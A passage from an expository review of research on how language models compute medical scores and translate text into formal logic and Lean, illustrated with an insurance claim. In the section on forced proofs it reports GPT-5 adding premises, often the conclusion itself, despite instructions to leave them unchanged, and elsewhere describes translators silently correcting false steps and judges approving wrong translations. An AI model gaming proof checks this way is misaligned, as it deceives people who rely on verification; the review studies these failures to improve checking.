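Wang, Xia and colleagues graded the formula, the extracted values and the arithmetic separately, and counted an answer as correct only if every step was correct. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 62.7% to 43.6%. Part of the fall may come from a stricter rounding rule, since the original test accepted most numerical answers within 5%. They then tested two remedies on a small model, Llama 3.1 8B: supplying the formula, and having the model write Python for an interpreter to run. The table shows the number of errors of each type in 940 questions. One answer can contain several types.

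| Type of error | Chain of thought | Code only | Formula only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 426 | 91 | 318 | 74 |
| Wrong formula | 757 | 776 | 211 | 170 |
| Wrong value extracted | 301 | 416 | 213 | 237 |
| Missing input | 308 | 430 | 142 | 131 |
| Clinical meaning misjudged | 305 | 318 | 238 | 223 |

Running code removed most arithmetic errors but none of the other types in the table. Extraction errors fell only when the model received the formula, presumably because the formula specifies which values to look for. I would not conclude much from the apparent rise in extraction errors with code alone.

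 Another language model assigned the labels, and for this type of error they matched those of medical experts only about 75% of the time.

The test's reference answers came from a pipeline much like the ones it is used to evaluate. GPT-4 extracted the facts, medical professionals reviewed them, and Python scripts computed the answers. In *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro recompute every answer five times without seeing the original. A recomputed answer counted only if at least four runs agreed, or if three agreed and another came close. By this measure, 286 of the 1,047 reference answers (27%) were probably wrong or impossible to compute from the note.

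Physicians then worked out 50 of the most disputed answers themselves. They agreed with the recomputed answer in 37 cases and with the original in 10. Some of the 286 original answers may therefore be right after all, but the estimate also leaves out 160 notes on which the five runs did not agree enough.

In one faulty case, GPT-4 seems to have recorded a patient's haemoglobin as albumin, a different blood protein. The resulting value was physiologically impossible, so a simple range check would have caught it. Such a check couldn't resolve other disputes, because many notes cover several visits and the question often doesn't specify the date for the score.

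*MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think* (Krohn-Grimberghe, 2026) also reports more than 20 errors in the scripts for the 55 calculators. One script looked for an entry called `liver_diease`, missing the first "s", so it gave every patient with liver disease zero points for it, even if the language model had extracted that fact correctly.

Krohn-Grimberghe also showed how much of the difficulty came from having to remember formulas. Supplying the calculator's specification raised the accuracy of GLM-4.6V, a mid-range model, from 52% to 81.5%, and some extra guidance raised it to 82%. GPT-5.2 then solved 140 of the 198 questions that GLM-4.6V still got wrong. Of the other 58, the audit attributed 29 to errors by GPT-5.2 and the rest to faulty reference answers or ambiguity. If GPT-5.2 would also have solved everything GLM-4.6V solved, its own errors would be about 3% of the test.

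Zhong, Luo and colleagues (2026) measured extraction most directly, in *Tool-Augmented Large Language Models for Reliable Medical Calculation from Patient Notes*. GPT-5.5 wrote one Python program for each of the 55 calculators. Qwen3-8B, a small model trained for the task, extracted the inputs from 1,100 notes in a corrected version of the test. It got 97.47% of the inputs right, but only 86.73% of the final answers were correct.

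Of the 146 wrong answers, 80 involved an extraction error. The calculators need about six inputs on average, so independent errors at this rate would affect up to 14% of notes. Extraction errors made only about 7% of the answers wrong, which suggests that they cluster in difficult notes or often don't change the result.

One that did make a difference concerns a 47-year-old man with chest pain risk factors including diabetes and high blood pressure. The calculator gives one point for one or two risk factors and two points for three or more. The note mentions that he takes atorvastatin, a cholesterol-lowering drug, but the model recorded high cholesterol as false, and the program returned a score of 4 instead of 5. The prompt had told the model to enter "false" for absent criteria, so the record looks the same whether the note rules out high cholesterol or the model simply missed it. (The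 reference answer is debatable as well, since doctors also prescribe such drugs to people with diabetes whose cholesterol is normal.)

Zhong and colleagues attribute the other 66 wrong answers to the programs because every extracted input matched the reference. But the programs failed on only about 56 notes when given the reference inputs directly. So in at least ten cases, an input that counted as a match still led to a different result, perhaps because of its unit or format.

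Other failures clearly came from the program. One question asked for the dose of another steroid equivalent to a patient's hydrocortisone, and the model extracted every fact correctly. But the program checked whether the drug's name contained "cortisone" before it checked for "hydrocortisone", so it treated the drug as cortisone and returned 4.89 mg instead of 6.03 mg.

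## Whether the program or formulas mean what the text means

The steroid program gave the wrong dose even though the language model had extracted every fact correctly, and the same thing can happen to Ana. Her insurer pays 80% of the costs above €500, so the program should subtract the excess and then take the percentage. Suppose the language model puts these steps in the opposite order:

```
payout = 0.80 * covered - 500
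```

The interpreter prints 700.0 instead of 800.0 with no error message, and every extracted fact matches Ana's file. Since 0.8 × (c − 500) equals 0.8c − 400, this line underpays by exactly €100 on any claim with more than €625 of covered costs, which a check for implausible payouts would not catch.

The program runs, but it is not a faithful translation of Ana's policy. A proof can likewise be correct and still rest on an unfaithful translation. In Lean, a language for writing mathematics, the author states premises and a theorem and then writes a proof, and the software checks every step. *The Signal-Coverage Matrix* (2026) points out that Lean reports every badly formed statement but gives no warning about a well-formed one with a reversed inequality or a missing condition.

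### What the symbols stand for

The names in a formula such as `Abroad(bill_2)` suggest its meaning to a reader, but they don't affect a solver's result. Every proof would still work if someone replaced the formula with `P(b)` throughout. Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026) therefore argue in *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization* that nobody can judge whether a formula is faithful to the text without knowing what each symbol is supposed to mean. They recommend supplying the vocabulary with an explanation of each symbol in ordinary language.

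They also show that one sentence can have several correct translations. "Every student passed some exam" can become a relation between students and exams, or a single property, `PassedSomeExam(x)`. Both are fine for that sentence, but the single property is useless if the next question is which exam a student passed. Similarly, `Abroad(bill)` is enough for Ana's policy until the insurer adds an exception for treatment elsewhere in the European Union, because the formulas then need to record the country.

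The vocabulary also has to be consistent, as the example of `Dog` and `CuteDog` showed. *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) describes a system for checking short arguments. In one example, the premises used `computer(x)` but the conclusion used `noncomputer(x)`, and the solver could not treat these as opposites.

A formula can match the wording of a text but differ in meaning, because its symbols already have definitions. Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compilation*, had language models translate 227 statements from university mathematics textbooks into Lean. One was that any nonempty set of square matrices closed under multiplication and inverses contains the identity matrix. The Lean version followed this almost word for word. But Lean's mathematical library defines the "inverse" of a matrix that has none as the zero matrix, so a set containing only the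 zero matrix meets both conditions without containing the identity. Three human reviewers gave this translation 10, 5 and 2 points out of 10.

### Ways to get a formula wrong

Suppose Ana's policy excludes every bill from abroad. In first-order logic, with x standing for any bill, a faithful translation is

∀x (Abroad(x) → Excluded(x)).

Here ∀ means "for every", ∃ means "for at least one", → means "if … then", ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not". The table shows some possible errors in this rule and the rest of the formalization.

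| Error | What the language model writes | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong connective | ∀x (Abroad(x) ∧ Excluded(x)) | Every bill is from abroad and excluded |
| Wrong quantifier | ∃x (Abroad(x) → Excluded(x)) | At least one bill is excluded if it is from abroad |
| Wrong direction | ∀x (Excluded(x) → Abroad(x)) | Every excluded bill is from abroad |
| Wrong scope | (∀x Abroad(x)) → (∀x Excluded(x)) | If all the bills are from abroad, they are all excluded |
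| Omitted premise | No formula for the exclusion | Nothing is excluded for being from abroad |
| Invented premise | Emergency(bill_2) | The treatment in Boston was an emergency |
| Conclusion as premise | Covered(bill_2) | The policy covers the Boston bill, which was the question |
| Contradictory premises | Abroad(bill_2) and ¬Abroad(bill_2) | Bill 2 is from abroad and is not from abroad |

The formula with the wrong quantifier is almost always true, because an "if … then" statement counts as true whenever its first part is false. A single Lisbon bill is enough to make the formula true, whatever happens to the Boston one. People make this mistake too. Brunello, Geatti and colleagues (2025) studied MALLS, a widely used collection of sentences with matching formulas, in *Do LLMs Really Struggle at NL-FOL Translation?* They found that the guidelines for the people who checked MALLS allowed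 "A turtle has a shell and can swim" to be translated into a formula of this form, which is true even if there are no turtles.

Contradictory premises do the most damage because any conclusion follows from them. A solver proves a conclusion by checking that no case makes all the premises true and the conclusion false. If the premises can't all be true together, no such case exists, so the solver would "prove" that the insurer owes Ana €0 or €1 million as readily as €800.

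Longer sentences give the language model more chances to make mistakes. *Divide and Translate* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "The Sales division is toured on two consecutive days, and on no other days." GPT-4o translated the first half correctly. For the second half it wrote, in effect, that if Sales is toured on neither a given day nor the next, then it is not toured on the given day. That is true of any schedule, so a solver would accept tours on Monday, Tuesday and Friday. In the paper's tests with GPT-4o, now an old model, translation became much less accurate as the formulas became more complex.

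Formulas that leave out part of the text's meaning usually make a solver miss conclusions that follow from the text. *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026) reports 11 cases in which a misread sentence led the solver Z3 to the wrong verdict, and in all 11 Z3 rejected a valid argument. In one, the system read "There are no humans that are not made of glass" as saying that no humans are made of glass. Formulas that add to the text's meaning are more worrying, because the solver can then produce a valid proof of something the text does not support.

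### Do language models force their proofs?

A language model that writes both the premises and the proof could always succeed by writing convenient premises. In *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026) tested whether two 2025 models, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, do this. They looked for mistranslations, whatever their cause, that allowed a proof when a faithful translation would not have.

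The models worked on 303 problems. 203 came from FOLIO, each a short story with a conclusion to label true, false or uncertain, and 100 were yes-or-no questions from Multi-LogiEval. The models wrote their formulas and proofs in Lean 4 and had up to three attempts to produce code that Lean accepted. They completed every condition three times.

In the one-pass design, the model wrote the premises, the theorem and the proof together. Kim and colleagues tried three versions of the instructions:

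- The model could choose its answer freely.
- It had to prove that the conclusion was true and, in a separate run, that it was false, or else report failure.
- It had the same task, plus a hint that a literal translation might not be enough, and no example of how to report failure.

Lean accepted 87–99% of the code, and the models mostly gave up when they couldn't find a proof. When they could choose which answer to give, 94–98% of their answers other than "uncertain" were correct. When they had to prove a particular answer, they reported failure in 40–76% of cases.

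Another language model, Claude Opus 4.5, then judged the translations behind 124 wrong answers and found 29 unfaithful. Of these, 11 added common knowledge that the text did not state, and 4 had a wrong quantifier, the next most frequent error. The hint seems to have had some effect, since the judge found 17 of 49 translations unfaithful with it and 12 of 75 without it. Kim and colleagues conclude that there was no systematic forcing of proofs, which seems fair given such small numbers.

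The other 95 wrong answers are puzzling, because if a translation is faithful and Lean accepts a proof from it, the conclusion follows from the text. Either the benchmark's answer was wrong, the judge missed an error in the translation, or the model reported an answer that its proof did not establish.

Some FOLIO problems were faulty. In one, a premise is that James works in the lab, and the next is that he neither works in the lab nor has a part-time job. A faithful translation of this story is contradictory, so a model can prove the conclusion true in one run and false in another without making a mistake. Depending on the model and instructions, there were between 7 and 11 problems whose conclusions were proved both true and false. After the researchers removed eight faulty problems, between 0 and 4 of these contradictory results remained.

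### Fixing the formulas first

One precaution is to finalize the translation before attempting a proof. In the two-stage design, the model first wrote the premises and the theorem, with a placeholder for the proof. It then received this formalization and the original text, with instructions to fill in the proof and change nothing else.

GPT-5 often disobeyed. It added premises in 107 of its 909 runs. Kim and colleagues set aside two of these because the problems were faulty, and had the judge classify the other 105:

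| What GPT-5 added | Cases |
|---|---|
| The conclusion itself | 59 |
| Common knowledge missing from the text | 17 |
| A fact with no basis in the text or common knowledge | 13 |
| A contradiction | 12 |
| A mistranslated premise | 2 |
| Nothing unfaithful | 2 |

The added premises came from 88 problems. On 73 of these, GPT-5 added a premise in some runs but not in others, and the runs with an added premise took more attempts on average (2.06 versus 1.31). This suggests that GPT-5 usually tried a proof without an added premise first.

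The instructions may also have encouraged the model to change the premises. The second stage asked for a valid proof, and its only example was a successful one, whereas the one-pass design with a free choice had included an example whose correct answer was "uncertain". The model also couldn't go back and correct the first-stage translation if it was inadequate. The experiment therefore doesn't show that separating the stages makes a model less honest in general, but it does show that telling a model to leave the premises alone is not enough. Software can enforce that instruction by comparing the two versions of the premises, which is how Kim and colleagues found the 107 cases.

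DeepSeek-R1 changed or added to the fixed premises in only two runs. Yet the accuracy of its definite answers on FOLIO fell from 94% in the free one-pass design to 78% in the two-stage design, while GPT-5's fell from 94% to 71%. Kim and colleagues trace DeepSeek-R1's errors to mistranslated premises in the first stage. Comparing the stages could not reveal these mistranslations because they appeared in both.

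Case 177 shows the difference between the models. One premise is "The United States won the most medals in Tokyo", and the conclusion is that the United States won the most medals in the last summer Olympic games. The premise is about a place and the conclusion is about an event. To connect them, the formalization needs the fact that those Games took place in Tokyo, and a rule such as this one:

HeldIn(event, place) ∧ WonAt(country, place) → WonAt(country, event)

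Even this rule is too broad, because Tokyo also hosted the 1964 Games, where the Soviet Union won the most medals. But without a rule like it, the conclusion does not follow from the formulas.

GPT-5 translated the premise faithfully as `WonMostMedalsInLocation US Tokyo` and the conclusion as `WonMostMedalsInEvent US LastOlympics`, but it could not derive the conclusion from the premise. In the second stage, it added the conclusion as a premise and "proved" it in one step. It still reported "uncertain", apparently because it treated the added premise as illegitimate.

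DeepSeek-R1 translated both the premise and the conclusion as `wonMostMedals US lastOlympic`, so the proof was trivial and nothing had to be added. Its chain of thought included the observation that reading the premise as being about the event "would make the theorem trivial". It answered "true", which matches the benchmark. Scoring only the answers would mark DeepSeek-R1 right and GPT-5 wrong, although GPT-5 translated the premise better.

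The judge missed DeepSeek-R1's mistranslation and another in which "a design by Max" became a design that Max *adores*. When Kim and colleagues checked 50 of the judge's verdicts by hand, they found six errors it had missed and some correct formulas it had rejected. Most of the checking focused on suspicious cases, such as wrong answers or altered premises, so unfaithful translations that led to correct answers could easily have gone uncounted.

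Reference formulas written or checked by people are not a reliable standard either. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026) reports annotation errors in 42.5% of FOLIO's validation set and 42% of the MALLS test set. Correcting them changed the estimated performance of language models by up to 23 points. These errors matter for the check of the judge, which used FOLIO's formulas as its reference, but not for the count of 107 added premises, which came from comparing the model's own two versions.

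*Verifying Human-Written Reasoning References* (2026) examines 39 human-written reasoning steps whose translations did not follow from the premises. The person had reasoned badly in 21 cases, the translation of the step was wrong in 11, and the dataset's own formulas were wrong in 7, so it is hard to tell from a failed check alone where the error lies.

### The choice of formal language

The language model's accuracy also depends on the formal language it has to write. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Selection of Symbolic Languages for Improving LLM Logical Reasoning*, had GPT-4 translate the same problems into three formal languages, each with its own solver. These are the results for LogicalDeduction, the set of ordering puzzles:

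| Formal language | Translations that run | Right among those | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic programming (if–then rules) | 74.3% | 42.0% | 36.3% |
| First-order logic | 32.0% | 88.8% | 42.0% |
| Constraints for Z3 | 93.7% | 94.7% | 90.0% |

The overall figures seem to include a random guess among five options after every failed run. For first-order logic, 32.0% of runs succeeded and 88.8% of those gave the right answer, which is about 28% of all puzzles. Guessing on the other 68% adds about 14 points.

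The two weaker languages failed in different ways. Most of the first-order translations did not run, but those that did were usually right. The if–then rules ran much more often but gave the wrong answer more than half the time. An auditor would probably prefer the first-order failures, because it is obvious when a translation does not run.

No single language was best for everything. On the ProofWriter puzzles, first-order logic scored 95.5% and the constraints scored 63.8%. When GPT-4 chose a language for each problem, it scored 96% on a mix of three problem sets, compared with 80% for the best single language.

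*Intermediate Languages Matter* (Beiser, Penz and Musliu, 2025) compared four languages across seven models, from small open ones to DeepSeek-R1. First-order logic did best, averaging 65%, and Pyke, a logic programming language, did worst, averaging 46%. But the ranking changed from model to model, and many of the differences were small enough to be chance. Two of the four languages were the same logic in different notation, solved by the same prover, yet they averaged 65% and 60%. That gap could also be chance, although notation did cause some of the mistakes.

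In answer set programming, another of the four languages, the models confused two kinds of negation, a mistake that could matter a great deal in an insurance system. A minus sign in front of a fact means that the fact is false, while `not` works like Prolog's `\+`. The models sometimes wrote both at once, as in `-not p1(wren)`, which the solver rejects. If a model wrote only `not` where it needed the minus sign, the program could run without an error and cover Ana's Boston bill whenever its location was missing from the facts, as the Prolog rule did.

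These results come from old models, and the percentages would probably change with current ones. But the difference between the two negations is a property of the language, so it remains even when a stronger model writes the program.

### What newer models get wrong

For models released in 2026, the best evidence comes from mathematics. Zhang and colleagues counted a Lean translation as acceptable if it compiled and two language models each gave it at least 9 points out of 10 for keeping the meaning. Their system, built on GPT-5.2, could search Lean's library and read Lean's error messages. Its translations compiled for 87.2% of the 227 statements but were acceptable for only 57.7%. Human reviewers looked at all 67 translations that compiled but scored too low on meaning, and a majority agreed that 54 were wrong.

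With access to error messages, GPT-5.2 produced more acceptable translations, but also more that compiled and were unacceptable. Without any tools, it wrote 54 translations that compiled, of which 45 were acceptable. With error messages, it wrote 203 that compiled, of which 127 were acceptable, so the number of unacceptable ones that compiled rose from 9 to 76. A model that keeps revising until the errors stop can end up with a statement that differs from the original.

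Training can encourage similar behavior. In *FaithformBench*, Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026) altered 12,784 correct steps from mathematical solutions to make each one false. Eight models translated both versions into Lean, and a separate prover tried to prove each translation. A faithful translation of a false step should also be false, but small models specially trained in translation often produced a provable one. Cornish and colleagues call this silent correction.

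In one example, the altered step relied on the equation 3ˣ = 5. The specialized translator Kimina declared x to be a natural number, although it had correctly allowed any real number in the unaltered version. No natural number solves the equation, so the premises were contradictory and the false step became provable. Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro silently corrected errors much less often than the specialized models. Silent correction matters most when people use the translation to check a chain of thought, because it hides the mistakes they are looking for.

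The newest models tested make far fewer errors. Without tools, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 wrote code that compiled for 94.3% and 96.0% of the textbook statements, respectively. GPT-5.2, now the only judge, accepted each model's translations of 83.3% of the statements, compared with 20.7% for its own translations without tools. It rejected 54 translations that compiled. A closer review by Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol found translation errors in only four of these and attributed the other rejections to errors by the judge or defective statements in the textbooks.

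The true number of errors is probably somewhat higher. The review missed about one error in six when Zhang and colleagues compared it with human verdicts, Opus 5.5 was partly reviewing its own work, and nobody reviewed the translations that GPT-5.2 had accepted. The textbooks are also public, so both models may have seen them in training. Still, the improvement over GPT-5.2 is far too large for these problems to explain.

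It is less clear how much of this carries over to an insurance policy. Lean's library already defines matrices, groups and continuous functions, so the translator can use a vocabulary that mathematicians have agreed on. Brunello, Geatti and their colleagues found that even 2025 models translated single sentences well when given the vocabulary in advance. For Ana's policy, the language model has to define the vocabulary itself. For example, it must specify whether `Abroad` describes where the patient was, where the hospital is or where the bill came from. All three are Boston for her bill, but the patient's location would be Lisbon if she had stayed there and consulted the Boston doctor by video.

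## Catching translation errors without a correct answer to compare

Nobody has a correct set of formulas for Ana's policy, or for most other texts that people want to formalize. Researchers therefore look for signs of a bad translation that they can detect without a correct answer to compare. Each of these checks catches some errors but misses errors of a characteristic kind.

### Translating the text more than once

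The simplest check is to formalize the same sentence several times with the same vocabulary, using different language models or separate attempts by one model. A solver then searches for a case in which the formulas disagree. If no such case exists, the formulas are equivalent.

Suppose one translation of Ana's policy is `0.80 * (covered - 500)` and another is `0.80 * covered - 500`. The solver might return `covered = 1500`, for which the formulas give €800 and €700. A clerk who can't read formulas can still work out which amount is correct under the policy.

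Repetition catches slips that vary from one attempt to the next, but not a mistake that every translator makes. How much this matters depends on how often translators go wrong together. Take three translators who each get 10% of sentences wrong. If their errors are independent, and in the worst case identical whenever they coincide, all three are wrong together in

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1%

of cases. Now suppose that one sentence in twenty misleads all three in the same way, and that their remaining errors are independent. Each translator is still wrong 10% of the time, but all three are now wrong together in about 5% of cases, which is fifty times as often.

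In that case, about 5.8% of the sentences on which all three translators agree have a wrong translation, compared with 0.14% if all errors are independent. With ten translators, the figure rises to about 8%. All ten still agree on wrong translations of the misleading sentences, but they agree less often on correct translations because any one of them can make a mistake.

Agreement between translations is good evidence that a formula is not a random error, but much weaker evidence that it is right. Disagreement is more informative because it means that at least one formula is wrong or the sentence has more than one meaning. Amazon uses redundant translation in its policy checker and has measured a gain from it, but the size of any such gain depends on how many errors the translators share.

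### The round trip

A round-trip check also compares two formulas. The language model formalizes the text, translates the formula back into ordinary language, and then formalizes that back-translation without access to the original. A solver checks whether the two formulas are equivalent.

This procedure only directly detects changes of meaning introduced after the original formula, so it can miss errors in the formula itself. If the model wrongly writes `0.80 * covered - 500`, an accurate back-translation is "The insurer pays 80% of covered costs, minus €500". An accurate formalization of that sentence is the same wrong formula, so the check passes. An exclusion that the model drops at the start is also missing from every later step. The check could still be useful indirectly, because a rule that was hard to formalize the first time is probably hard to formalize again.

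*Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, 2026) tested the idea on 150 traffic rules and 77 hunting and fishing rules from Texas law, with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 as translators. Both models worked from a fixed vocabulary, and each translation was a separate call with no memory of the others.

When the formulas differed, a language model read the rule, both formulas and the back-translation, and identified the earliest step that had changed the meaning. The system redid that step with the diagnosis in the prompt, then redid the later steps and compared the formulas again. It repeated this process for up to three rounds. The researchers also tried repairing a random step and starting over from the original rule. The table shows the share of rules whose formulas matched.

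| Rules and model | No repair | Random step | Start over | Diagnosed step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic, Claude Opus 4.6 | 44.7% | 66.7% | 64.7% | 85.3% |
| Traffic, GPT-5.2 | 61.3% | 78.7% | 84.7% | 82.7% |
| Wildlife, Claude Opus 4.6 | 62.3% | 77.9% | 81.8% | 85.7% |
| Wildlife, GPT-5.2 | 67.1% | 77.6% | 85.5% | 78.9% |

GPT-5.2 did better by starting from scratch than by following its own diagnoses, because those diagnoses placed the fault in the original formalization 83% of the time for the traffic rules and 97% for the wildlife rules. Much of this pattern came from the prompt, which instructed it to check the steps in order and stop at the first fault. With Claude's diagnoses, GPT-5.2's match rates rose to 90.7% on the traffic rules and 94.7% on the wildlife rules. Claude's small lead over starting from scratch on the wildlife rules disappeared in two repeat runs.

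The match rate can rise without the formulas getting better. Claude blamed the original formalization in only 25% of its diagnoses on the traffic rules, so most of the repairs left the formula a user would rely on unchanged and at best removed a false alarm.

Amrollahi and colleagues had a small language model compare each rule with its back-translation to see whether matching formulas were more faithful. Before any repair, the model labeled the two texts unrelated or contradictory for 15% of the rules that passed the round trip and 24% of those that failed. The difference is real but not large, and the small model is unreliable on legal text.

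One of the researchers also judged 25 of Claude's formalizations without knowing which had passed the round trip. Of the 14 that had passed, 13 were faithful, as were 8 of the 11 that had failed. The other four each had one detail wrong. The sample is too small to establish a difference between the groups, but the results suggest that many failed round trips are false alarms.

For 26 rules, no repair method worked in at least one of the four combinations of rules and model. Some of these rules needed a term that the vocabulary lacked, and others had nested conditions with "and" and "or". The rest involved exceptions or thresholds that depended on another quantity. The back-translation tended to restate an exception as a positive rule, and the next step then reversed its meaning. This is discouraging for insurance, where exceptions and thresholds are much of a typical policy.

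### Testing numbers and looking for empty claims

Trying a formula on a few numbers can expose errors that are hard to spot by reading it. With €600 of covered costs, `0.80 * covered - 500` gives −20, but an insurer can't owe Ana a negative amount. On larger claims the result is positive, so someone has to work out the right amount by hand to notice the error.

Mathematical equations are easier to test because the two sides should be equal at every permitted value. Mei and Douglas (2026), in *Beyond LLM Judge*, use this property to check translations of a standard reference work on mathematical functions into Lean. Their system converts a Lean statement into code for a numerical library, picks points from the stated domain and compares the two sides at those points. The test catches many wrong signs, factors and indices. It misses equations that fail only at isolated points. It also misses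 domains that are too narrow, because the equation still holds at every point tested. Many limits and infinite sums can't be tested this way.

A statement with contradictory premises is vacuously true, so it passes such tests because no case can refute it. For simple formulas, a solver can find the contradiction by checking the premises alone. In advanced mathematics, the contradiction may be too hard for a solver to find.

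Mei and Douglas test statements that already have a proof by replacing the conclusion with a meaningless placeholder and running the proof again. If Lean still accepts it, the proof works for any conclusion, most likely because the premises are contradictory. The test does not catch a premise that is wrong but compatible with the others, such as an invented statement that Ana's treatment in Boston was an emergency.

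Both tests detect statements that are false or empty, so they can miss an unfaithful translation that is neither. If a translator corrects a false sentence without saying so, the translation is true and passes the numerical test.

### A second language model as judge

A language model can compare the text with the formula or with a back-translation of the formula. In principle, this can catch any kind of error, including a missing exclusion, but language models have often been unreliable judges.

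*miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh, 2025) examined translations of miniF2F, a collection of 488 competition problems. The specialized translator Herald had up to 128 attempts at each problem. An automatic judge that compared back-translations with the originals accepted a translation for 97.5% of the test problems, but human reviewers accepted only 62.7%. For another translator, Kimina, the figures were 98.4% and 90.6%.

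With a single attempt per problem, the result reversed, and the automatic judge accepted fewer translations than the reviewers did. It accepted 49.6% of Herald's translations and 58.6% of Kimina's, while the reviewers accepted 55.3% and 88.1%. The results probably differ because 128 attempts give the judge many chances to accept a wrong translation. A judge that is too strict on average can still be far too lenient when a system keeps trying until a translation is accepted.

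Such a system may also drift towards easier problems. Yousefzadeh and Cao (2025) point out in *Advocate for Complete Benchmarks for Formal Reasoning* that if nobody compares the theorem with the original text after the proof, the pipeline gets full credit for proving a simplified version.

Judges can also flag too many errors that aren't there. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, asked GPT-5.2 about six types of error in each of 92 problems with known labels. The model found 91% of the errors, but only 24% of the errors it flagged were real.

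Having a model review its own work is even riskier. *AI4SLT* (2026) reports three false Lean statements that survived several rounds of review by the AI working on them. The system kept failing to prove them and proposed larger and larger rewrites, until a person constructed counterexamples. Repeated failure to find a proof can therefore be a sign that the statement is wrong.

### Combining the checks

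Mei and Douglas combined the numerical and emptiness tests with two language-model judges and accepted a translation only if none of them flagged a problem. They compared this with other methods on 471 statements about special functions, 351 translations from the data that Zhang and colleagues released, and 367 from ProofNet, a collection of undergraduate problems.

Their main measure is the accepted-error rate, the share of accepted translations that are wrong. Each cell below shows this rate first, then the share of correct translations that the method rejected.

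| Method | Special functions | Textbook statements | ProofNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| All checks combined | 4.8% / 45.1% | 1.9% / 38.4% | 9.2% / 14.7% |
| GPT-5.5 as judge | 15.7% / 17.6% | 4.4% / 11.4% | 14.8% / 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 as judge | 31.0% / 12.1% | 9.2% / 3.3% | 21.4% / 0.6% |

The combination let through the fewest errors on all three sets, but it also rejected many correct translations. On special functions it missed 5 of 289 wrong translations, while GPT-5.5 missed 28. This set favours the combination, because 76 of the errors were included after the numerical or emptiness test found them during the project. The other two sets don't have this problem, and the combination's advantage on them is smaller.

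The accepted-error rate also depends on what share of the translations being checked are wrong. More than 60% of the special-function statements were wrong, many of them deliberately. If only 5% of a batch were wrong, and those errors were no harder to find, the same system would have an accepted-error rate of about 0.2%, and GPT-5.5 about 0.6%.

Some of the rejections that count as false alarms were justified. Experts who reviewed the alarms on textbook translations labelled correct found 61 real defects, 43 of which came from faults in the textbook statement itself. The numerical test had flagged 41 translations labelled correct, and all 41 were defective. Zhang and colleagues had already listed 18 of their statements as false as written, missing context or containing an undefined term.

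Every language-model judge in the comparison missed two cases. One concerned the zeros of the Fresnel integral, the points where the function equals zero. The reference work lists the zeros in one quarter of the plane by their distance from the origin, but the Lean version listed them from left to right. No such list can exist, because there are zeros arbitrarily close to the left edge of that region, so none comes first. The theorem was therefore vacuously true because its premises were contradictory. The back-translation looked right and Lean accepted the proof, and only the placeholder test flagged a problem.

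In the other case, a statement about power series claimed that a single constant C would always bound a certain error. For the function eᶻ, one instance of the claim is

|z| ≤ C|z|².

Dividing by |z|² gives C ≥ 1/|z|, which no constant can satisfy as z approaches zero. Only the numerical test flagged the statement. But the judges who called the Lean version faithful were right, because it accurately translated a false sentence. The numerical test checked whether the statement was true, not whether the translation was faithful.

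### Translating a whole proof

A written proof can contain many steps, each of which needs a faithful translation. In *ProofFlow* (Cabral, Do and colleagues, 2025), a language model first graphs which steps rely on which others. The system then formalizes each step as a small theorem that may use only the steps it relies on as premises.

Without this restriction, a prover can take shortcuts. In one example, it proved step 3 from step 1, although the written proof derived step 3 from step 2. The Lean proof was valid, but it did not check the person's argument.

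If ProofFlow can't prove a step that its judge rated as faithfully translated, it tries to prove the step's negation. If that succeeds, it attributes the error to the original text, although a mistranslation that the judge missed would give the same result.

Cabral and colleagues tested ProofFlow on 184 undergraduate-level proofs. They scored each step from 0 to 1 for faithfulness, and a step got zero if Lean rejected it or if it used the wrong premises. ProofFlow averaged 0.545, compared with 0.123 for translating the whole proof at once. About 53% of the steps had no errors. Translation failed on 39% of steps, and the search for a proof failed on only 6%. These results come from 2025 models and were judged by a language model, so the exact figures matter less than the large share of translation failures.

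One alternative is to use translations only as hints. *Guiding LLM-based Loop Invariant Synthesis via Feedback on Local Reasoning Errors* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes LORIS, a system in which a language model proposes a property of a loop in a computer program. If the proposal fails, the model generates an explanation of why it should have worked, and a solver checks a formalized version of the explanation for a faulty step. The model then revises its proposal. A separate tool checks the revision against the program itself, so a mistranslated explanation can waste a round but can't get a wrong property approved.

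### Why mathematics is the favourable case

Mathematics has advantages for these checks beyond Lean's shared library of definitions. A theorem is often only a sentence or two long. Experts read the formal statement, and some know both the subject and Lean. A theorem is supposed to be true, so a counterexample suggests that something has gone wrong. At Ana's insurer, by contrast, few people read logical formulas, and a counterexample can't show that an exclusion for treatment abroad is false, because the insurer decides what to exclude.

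Four years after the release of the miniF2F benchmark, Ospanov and colleagues found mismatches between the ordinary-language and formal versions of more than half of its problems. Many of the formal versions were easier than the originals, and 16 were impossible to prove.

Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checks on 13 versions of five collections, about 10,000 problems counting copies. The checks produced 4,833 warnings, 398 of them with a machine-checked certificate of a defect. Half of the 398 came from a collection that had entered problems as axioms, which a prover can cite as proof. Many of the other warnings concerned Lean's arithmetic conventions, such as computing 2 − 3 as 0 for natural numbers.

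*Maestro* (2026) reports that its system of cooperating AI provers proved 22 benchmark statements false. In one, the original problem was about f(1/2), but the formal version had `f 1/2`, which Lean parses as f(1) divided by 2.

More careful work still contains errors, although recent models are better at finding them. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), people formalized 50 theorems from a leading journal and reviewed the results. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra then found mistakes in 11 of the 50 formalizations. The models also found that 7 of the papers had left out a necessary assumption, usually a trivial one. The team fixed the problems before publication, and nobody has reported another mistranslation since.

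### Proofs of an easier question

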